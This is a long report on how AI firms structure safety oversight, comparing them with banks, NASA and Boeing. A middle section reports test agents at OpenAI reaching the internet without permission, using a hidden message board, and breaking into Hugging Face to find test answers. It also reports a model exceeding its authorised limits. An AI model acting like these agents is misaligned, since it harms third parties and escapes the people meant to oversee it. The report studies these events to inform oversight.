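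The data scientist had already answered part of this argument in the memo. Other employees could supply translation and local context, and an independent team could advise on the law. Public policy staff would explain decisions to politicians but not make them. According to the memo, Facebook already kept enforcement separate from public policy in its advertising policy, and Twitter had separate reporting lines for the two functions. Meta's reply to the Board gave this proposal some support, because Meta promised to involve regional operations staff with language and cultural expertise in managing the lists.

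Some of the data scientist's colleagues disagreed. One worried that independence would provoke governments into banning, taxing or breaking up the company, ending whatever good it did. This objection is serious because a ban on Facebook also silences the users who depend on it. Another colleague thought that Facebook already removed too much speech and would remove more under the proposed reforms.

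The dispute is partly about whether anyone should consider political consequences, and partly about who should do so and when. If reviewers decide whether a politician broke the rules, and an executive then openly overrules them because of the risk of a ban, the company has a record of the violation and of the reason for ignoring it. In the Singh case, Facebook did not keep these two decisions separate for six months. Nobody has tested whether Twitter's arrangement led to better decisions than Facebook's, so the case for separation rests on these examples and on reasoning about incentives.

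### Team break-ups and automated reviews

In December 2020, weeks after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team, which worked on election interference and other political harms. It spread the members across its other integrity teams and said this would extend their work to the whole company. Haugen, who had been on the team, said that after the decision she no longer trusted Facebook to pay for safety. Six months before the breakup, the team's engineering lead had argued for separating content policy from public policy.

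Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Microsoft had done the same with its ethics staff a year earlier.

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90% of Meta's reviews of privacy and integrity risks in new products and features. Product teams had generally needed approval from human reviewers. Under the new system, they would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex problems. The people who write the questionnaire and decide what counts as low risk therefore gain much of the reviewers' old influence, so it matters more whom they report to.

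### Kaplan takes over

In January 2025, Kaplan replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's most senior policy executive. About a week later, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* described how Meta also planned to move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter a perception of liberal bias. Kaplan defended the changes on Fox News, calling the old rules "too restrictive".

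Kaplan, the head of government relations, was now explaining the company's speech rules to the public, days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said whether it had first studied their effects on human rights, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. People who thought the old rules suppressed legitimate debate had reason to welcome the new ones, but that does not explain why Meta skipped its usual process. It is also unclear how much of the decision was Kaplan's, because Zuckerberg had the final say and may have wanted the same result.

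Bickert announced in March 2026 that she would stay until August and then leave for Harvard Law School. Horwitz (2026) reported in *Meta’s longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* that she was working on the handover with Kevin Martin, the head of Meta's global policy team. Meta therefore seems to have planned to keep its content rules close to its lobbyists, more than three years after the Board advised it to separate some of this work.

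### From posts to weapons tests

The Google staff who test AI models for weapons risks do a very different job from Meta's content policy staff. Meta makes millions of decisions about posts every day, and many affect a politician who can phone an executive to complain. Google tests only a few major models a year, and no senator has a personal stake in how well Gemini answers virology questions. A Google lobbyist would find it harder to trade a favourable test result for a politician's goodwill, and would usually know too little to dispute the result.

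Lawmakers already have strong opinions on whether chatbots manipulate people or make them dependent, so Meta's experience is a better guide to the pressures on the researchers who study chatbot users than to those on the other half of the AI Responsibility team.

Part of this precedent also applies to the weapons testers. In the cases of PragerU and Raja Singh, the Facebook staff who intervened did not need to dispute the original finding. They intervened later, when the company had to decide on an exception or a penalty. The equivalent step at Google is the final judgement on the weapons tests, which Global Affairs staff could influence without understanding the biology.

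Such influence would also be harder to detect at Google. At Facebook, anyone could see Singh's posts and ask why they were still online, and the data scientist could look for a pattern among many disputed publishers. Outsiders can't see an unreleased model's test results unless Google publishes them, and a few releases a year are not enough to reveal a pattern.

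## OpenAI: a safety committee above the commercial company

At Google, Microsoft and Meta, the people who wanted a launch and the people who questioned it ultimately answered to the same chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee above the chief executive can stop the release of a model. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the commercial company, an arrangement close to what DeepMind's founders sought from Google and didn't get. But its members are part-time directors, and the people who test the models and study how to control them work inside the company, under executives with products to sell.

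### Promises to the safety staff

In July 2023, OpenAI founded the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. That December, the team published its first results, on a method that might let people supervise superintelligent machines, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

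Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving its share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI had not publicly fixed an amount for each year, so it could always claim it would provide the rest later. An assurance to Google's evaluators about computing power would be just as hard to enforce unless it specified amounts and dates.

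Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. This is Leike's side of the story, but Fortune's sources supported his claim about computing power.

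OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very powerful AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment, which explained and promoted the company's mission, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, according to an audit of the company's promises by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Saachi Jain now holds that post.

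These closures show how easily executives can rearrange safety work at OpenAI, but they don't show that the company abandoned it, since it still employs many safety researchers. The committee's published powers cover models and safety practices, with no explicit authority over which teams exist or who runs them.

### A committee with the power to delay

OpenAI's board created the committee in late May 2024, after a series of departures from the safety team, according to Data Phoenix. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish the changes it had adopted, Security Magazine reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was initially a member, so he helped review his own management.

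Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it a permanent oversight body with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The critics at Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority.

Executives still make the ordinary decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees their decision. The committee can therefore use its power to stop executives only after it learns that they have accepted too much risk.

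### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024, OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. After a year of negotiations, both agreed in October 2025 not to object to a different plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own about 26% of it, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Special shares nevertheless let the foundation appoint and remove all the company's directors.

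The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most companies weigh the risk of a launch against the cost of delay, but under this rule the directors can't count shareholders' lost profit as part of that cost.

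A director could still take profit into account by sincerely arguing that an early launch serves the mission, since revenue pays for research and a delay may let a less careful rival take the lead. The rule also covers only directors, but executives and engineers make most safety decisions before a director hears of them. Breaches would be hard to prove unless someone wrote down that profit was the reason.

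The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, gives more detail on the committee:

- It belongs to the foundation, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors receive.
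- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

The agreement and the Delaware announcement name Kolter as chair but do not list the other members. His right to information covers only what the company's directors are told, so the agreement does not guarantee that a warning will reach him if it never reaches them.

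California can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. For a material change to the committee's authority, OpenAI owes only "advance notice", with no minimum period. The agreement binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, and gives employees no right to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in this case everyone. Her announcement lists OpenAI's commitments but does not explain how she would enforce them.

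Critics disagreed about these terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

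### Ten directors and no known staff

Kolter partly answered Weissman in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more information before final review had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than exists for most safety bodies, because Kolter spoke under oath and described the committee using its power. But the audit's extracts from his testimony don't identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevented a dangerous release or just asked for a little more testing.

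The committee is less separate from the company than its place in the structure suggests. In September 2026, the foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman and the heads of companies that buy its products. The agreement required a second director to sit only on the foundation's board by late October. OpenAI had not named one by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

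The coalition also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. DeepMind Health's reviewers had a budget to hire their own experts. OpenAI's committee has a stronger legal claim to resources than those reviewers had, but may not have used it. If the committee has no technical staff of its own, it has to rely on what the company tells it about the models.

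### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. The agents were trying to find answers to a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the model's full abilities.

Staff saw warning signs for about six weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and that one was using an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain recounted that on 27 June, other staff traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal server. The security team repaired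 it, and the tests resumed within days. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a security alert.

OpenAI's staff had enough access to see the problem, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. The published accounts mention no warning to the committee before the attack and don't say who approved restarting the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

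The committee's power to halt releases helped little here, because nobody was planning a release. It can also approve or reject safety practices in model development, so it could probably have demanded closer supervision of the tests if it had known about them. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but not in these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

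The committee's role is clearer after the attack. According to OpenAI's disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the company placed its review under the committee's oversight and regularly briefed the committee on new security controls. This shows that the committee received information, but not whether the committee changed anything.

### Pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, its next major model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But the framework, last updated in April 2025, did not yet specify those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite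 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework while it worked out how to handle Astra.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It now also required monitoring of all such training and testing involving its stronger models with access to tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures had delayed its research.

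OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decisions to "we", without naming an executive or mentioning the committee. So does OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, which disclosed that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and believed Astra was safe enough to release. The second announcement matters more for judging the structure, because the committee exists to check decisions like accepting the remaining risk of a model with critical abilities. The committee may well have approved the release in private.

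Later in September, OpenAI paused training of some of its most advanced models after security concerns, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The article does not say who ordered the pause.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched that month. The company said the update "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Reuters, the update had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

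Jain, the head of safety systems, told CNBC in explaining the decision that the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. Her role as spokesperson suggests that safety staff influenced the decision, but the company may have chosen her to explain a decision that others made. The reports do not mention the committee.

| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it in public | Committee's known role | What came before |
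|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting cyber tests in July | OpenAI, in a later account | None | Agents had brought down a server |
| Reviewing the intrusion | OpenAI | Oversight and regular briefings | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Pausing training and holding back the largest run | OpenAI, as "we" | Not mentioned | The intrusion and the finding about Astra |
| Restarting that run and clearing Astra for release | OpenAI, as "we" | Not mentioned | New safeguards and further tests |
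| Halting some training in September | Nobody named | Not mentioned | Security concerns |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain | Not mentioned | Poor results in internal tests |

### Did the structure work?

A defender of OpenAI's design can point out that the company held back its largest training run and cancelled a launch even while preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Kolter's two formal requests also came before the Hugging Face attack, so the committee had not waited for a scandal to use its power. The committee's silence in August and September proves little either way, since boards rarely publicise their instructions to managers.

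But the timing of the August pause suggests that the attack prompted it. Staff had seen agents break the rules in May and June. After the server failed in July, the company closed some of the security gaps and resumed its tests. It slowed its training only after the attack had become public. By then, executives at other AI companies were demanding details, Fortune (2026) reported. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's ability, which its own evaluators had measured, as its reasons for slowing down, so public pressure was not the whole cause.

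OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 after finding the problem in testing is the strongest evidence that its internal safeguards work. But officials and journalists were watching closely, Altman had just endorsed a call to slow AI development, and OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before, which reduced what it lost by cancelling. Google, which has no nonprofit committee above it, also restricted Gemini 4 Argon that month, so political pressure and the models' growing abilities may explain the caution at both companies.

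The incidents therefore explain the pauses better than the structure does, though the committee may have privately insisted on the pauses. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the dates when the committee approved or refused something. Under the 2025 agreement, it must publish a yearly report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include those details in the first report.

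### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but believes it was for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

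OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company's research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust". The company suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The three deny breaking any rules. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

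A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the case also shows a weakness in leaving safety staff under executives while a separate committee holds the final power. After losing their jobs, the researchers addressed an open letter to the committee, among others. If other staff conclude that talking to outsiders or pressing a concern is risky, the committee will hear fewer of the warnings it needs to decide whether to halt a release.

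### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, the day of the dismissals, and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

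CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That is close to what the 2025 agreement was supposed to prevent, but press accounts describe claims under California's general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, and mention none under the agreement. Bonta may have found the general laws easier to use. To show that the directors broke the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what they considered in making a decision, and the published accounts don't show that they made any decision about the July tests.

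## Banks, stock analysts, NASA and Boeing: what changed when reporting lines changed

The AI companies' reorganisations have no comparison group, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Microsoft had kept its ethics team intact in 2023 or Google had left its evaluators in DeepMind in 2026. Enough banks have changed the standing of their risk staff for statistical analysis, and official inquiries have examined how NASA and Boeing organised theirs.

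### Risk managers before the financial crisis

Banks employ risk managers, usually led by a chief risk officer, to estimate how much they could lose on their loans and trades. Traders earn bonuses for profitable bets, so they have a reason to take risks that pay a little in most years and lose a lot in a bad one. Many such bets failed together in 2007 and 2008, which let economists compare banks that had given their risk managers different amounts of power beforehand.

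Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies that held 78% of the country's banking assets. They searched company filings from 1994 to 2009 for six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
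- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the answers into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the banks differ. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves. The pay comparison involved some guesswork, because companies publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not one of them, they assumed a salary just below the fifth executive's.

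The index uses six facts to measure how much a bank seems to value its risk staff, and the reporting line is not one of them. What it measures is closer to how much weight a decision-maker gives the staff's warnings.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had falls 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the statistical model. That is a modest difference, a loss of about 4.1% to 4.4% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. Banks with a high score before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it, but Ellul and Yerramilli warned against relying on the size of those effects.

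Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported in a draft that high-scoring banks held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 version, they allowed for a curved relationship between a bank's size and its holdings, and the link was no longer statistically significant.

### Cautious banks or powerful risk managers?

A cautious bank may both hire a strong risk manager and make safer loans, so the risk manager would look effective even without having changed anything. But a bank that plans to take big risks may invest in risk management to survive them, which would make good risk managers look worse than they are.

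Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade. If banks learned from their losses, these banks should have strengthened their risk management most, but they didn't. This fits the idea that a bank has a lasting attitude to risk that shapes both the risks it takes and its risk department.

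Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude that stays the same. The index was still linked to smaller losses. They found the same link when they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. They used other banks because a change in one bank's attitude could not have caused its competitors' decisions. However, banks of similar size often share lines of business and face the same rules, so they may have become safer together for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations probably played a part and were hard to separate.

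The same problem affects any judgement of an AI company. If Google's leaders have come to care less about certain risks, they might move the evaluators and also release models earlier. Both would then result from the leaders' change in priorities, so reversing the move would not help much.

### Seven banks whose risk officers reported to the board

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the effect of the reporting line itself. They used 2006 data on 85 American banks and tracked the banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. The shares lost 26% on average.

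At the seven banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors, shares did about 24 percentage points better than those of otherwise similar banks. At the six where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, shares did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues argued that a chief executive who wants growth may not pass on or act on warnings that would slow it.

These effects are large, but they depend on 13 banks, so one or two lucky or unlucky ones could account for much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them. But a careful board might have both asked for direct reporting and kept the bank out of trouble. The researchers acknowledged that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out.

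Before the crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance director. Banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse than these banks, the opposite of what we would expect if having a senior risk officer protects a bank. Some of the banks that did worse may have appointed a senior risk officer because they were already taking unusual risks.

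Aebi and colleagues found that merely having a risk officer among the top executives made no clear difference to banks' share returns. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often, which in the main model meant more than six times a year. This probably reflects which banks set up committees, rather than harm done by the committees themselves. Still, the result suggests that outsiders learn little from a committee's name, which is also true of Google's Responsibility and Safety Council.

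### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test because it forced some banks to change. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

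*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study that compared banks that had to change with banks that already met the rules, before and after the law. The study also compared banks just above the $10 billion limit with banks just below it. It ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018. The new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect.

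In a working paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2019) found that risk fell after the law passed, but other parts of the law or the recovery from the crisis may explain the drop.

The rules for the largest banks also required the risk officer to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. This gave risk officers some of the access to directors that Aebi and colleagues had recommended, though it produced no measurable benefit. But banks that appointed a risk officer only when legally required to may have picked someone who wouldn't cause trouble. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above and below it, so the evidence on risk officers is weaker than the evidence on committees.

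Risk officers may even have led some banks to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, examined why banks bought many more new and complex derivatives after appointing risk officers. It suggests that the officers wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, and that these derivatives seemed to offer it. The study also draws on the idea of moral licensing, which is that people feel freer to take risks just after doing something responsible. An AI executive might similarly feel safer launching a model early because 90 people had tested it, without asking what they had found.

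### A wall between analysts and bankers

Investment banks employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy or sell. The banks also earn fees from the companies those analysts write about, by selling the companies' new shares or arranging their mergers. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, an analyst who criticised a client could cost the bank a large fee.

Regulators and New York's attorney general settled with ten of the largest investment banks in April 2003, and two more banks joined later, according to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*. They alleged that the banks' research had been tainted from about mid-1999 to mid-2001.

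The settlement gave analysts a reporting line separate from the bankers'. It also stopped bankers from setting the research budget, assessing analysts' work or choosing which companies they covered. Banks could not base analysts' pay on banking revenue or take analysts along when pitching to clients for business. The two departments had to work in separate areas, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to attend some of their conversations. Stock exchange and industry rules imposed similar limits on other brokerage firms. Facebook had no comparable separation between its lobbyists and the staff who enforced its content rules.

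Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' ratings before and after these changes and found that optimistic ratings became less common. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, though they were still reluctant to give it a bad rating.

The ratings also became less informative overall. Economists measure this by how strongly share prices react when an analyst publishes a rating. Optimistic ratings became more informative because they were rarer, but neutral and negative ones became less informative.

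A simpler rating scale probably caused part of the loss. Many firms replaced five grades, such as "strong buy" and "buy", with three, so an analyst could no longer show which of two good companies was better. Losing access to bankers may also have contributed. Bankers who prepare a share sale learn how a company's managers think and where its accounts are weak, and analysts who work with them can pick up some of this. Regulation FD, a rule from 2000, had already stopped companies from giving private information to favoured analysts. Chen and Palmon (2022) treat the rule and the settlement as separate changes to what analysts could learn, but it is easy to mix up their effects in studies that compare only the years before and after 2003.

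Later evidence gives the access explanation some support. After the settlement, analysts began naming their best ideas "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that these companies were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank, yet their shares were better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations. Knowing a client well could explain both findings, although an analyst's effort or talent could explain the second. The worst picks were more likely to serve the bank's own aims. Unlike ordinary investors, large institutions could tell good picks from bad ones.

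If AI evaluators move away from the developers, their reports could likewise become less flattering but also less useful. The stock analysts could partly make up for lost contact by reading the accounts that listed companies must publish. Google has no duty to give a team in another department equivalent information about an unfinished model.

### How analysts avoided review

The settlement also made the banks set up committees to review large changes in analysts' price targets, their predictions of what a share will be worth. Some research departments sent every change of 10% or more to the committee. Piorkowski (2024) found that analysts in these departments kept their changes just below 10% to avoid a review. The reviews slowed analysts down and showed little sign of making their targets less optimistic.

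Google's developers could similarly release several small updates, none of which seems to need a new full assessment, though nothing public suggests they have.

Other causes may explain part of the improvement in analysts' ratings. Share prices had collapsed after 2000, so some analysts would have become gloomier anyway. Punishment can also change behaviour without a wall between analysts and bankers. *Impact of Self Regulation on Quality of Financial Markets* (2024) reports Call, Sharp and Wong's finding that analysts at sanctioned firms lower their ratings afterwards. It is also unclear how much harm the old bias did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, found that the market as a whole already discounted conflicted analysts' opinions, even during the boom. A Google executive who knows that a report has passed through the policy department could discount it too,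 but would have to guess what the original said.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, nevertheless concluded in *Securities Research* that the reforms had helped with analysts' conflicts of interest. The reforms may also have made research harder to fund, because the bankers who had been a source of bias had also been a source of money. An article in Markets Media links the rules to a fall in research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies.

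### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The agency's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and people, and could not do detailed analyses of their own. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but accepted the engineers' analysis without challenging it.

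After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but left the shuttle's safety staff dependent on the shuttle programme.

The Columbia board therefore asked for an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The definition of an abnormal event mattered because foam had come loose on earlier flights, and managers had gradually started treating it as a maintenance problem. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to manage the shuttle's safety staff directly.

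NASA put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority and appointed specialists with power over the standards in their fields. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA soon replaced this system with one that worked through the engineering and safety organisations at its research and flight centres. The new system kept a reporting route to headquarters that bypassed the programme, but relied more on ordinary managers.

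In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam on the fuel tank posed a risk. Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely. Neither objector had a veto, but Griffin knew of their objections and had to take responsibility for going ahead. By contrast, the executives who approved Google's release of Bard may never have seen the reviewers' recommendation to stop.

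NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reorganisation made flights safer. The agency had lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)²², or about two in three. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer safe record would not have shown that the reorganisation was the cause.

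### Boeing's engineers and their two masters

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some engineers on Boeing's payroll certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf because it does not have enough staff to check everything itself. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them in a unit that the FAA supervised.

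In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, which was then developing the 737 MAX, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2019, Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units. It later restructured the management of the certification unit too. Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the review in February 2024.

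The panel found that the restructuring had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities to interfere with the certifying engineers or retaliate against them. Managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to choose who goes on unpaid leave. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed Boeing's safety culture differently. It relied mainly on documents, surveys and interviews, so it could describe the remaining dangers but not measure how much safer the restructuring had made the aircraft.

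Later findings support its caution. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

A panel had also blown off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not replaced four bolts. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight in the factory, and found the FAA's oversight ineffective too. A better reporting line for certifying engineers might not have prevented this, since the mistake happened on the production line. AI evaluators who examine only a finished model can similarly miss problems in the tests and training that come before it, as the Hugging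 Face intrusion showed.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

The evidence from NASA and Boeing suggests that Google's evaluators should look first at who controls their pay and budget. Boeing's certifiers could still suffer for an unwelcome decision after the company changed their management, and NASA's safety staff could not challenge the shuttle programme while it funded them. A separate budget for King's team would help only if Global Affairs could not cut it after a finding it disliked.

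The analysts' experience applies best to the researchers who study chatbot users, because those researchers depend most on what colleagues tell them. The bank studies apply least directly, because a bank can measure a possible loss in dollars, while Google has to judge whether a model might help someone carry out an attack that has never happened.

These industries also differ from AI in who can punish interference and what outsiders can count:

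| Field | Who required or made the change | Failures that outsiders can count | Who can act against interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Congress | Losses, bad loans and falls in share prices | Bank supervisors |
| Stock analysts | Regulators and New York's attorney general | Ratings that later prove wrong | Financial regulators |
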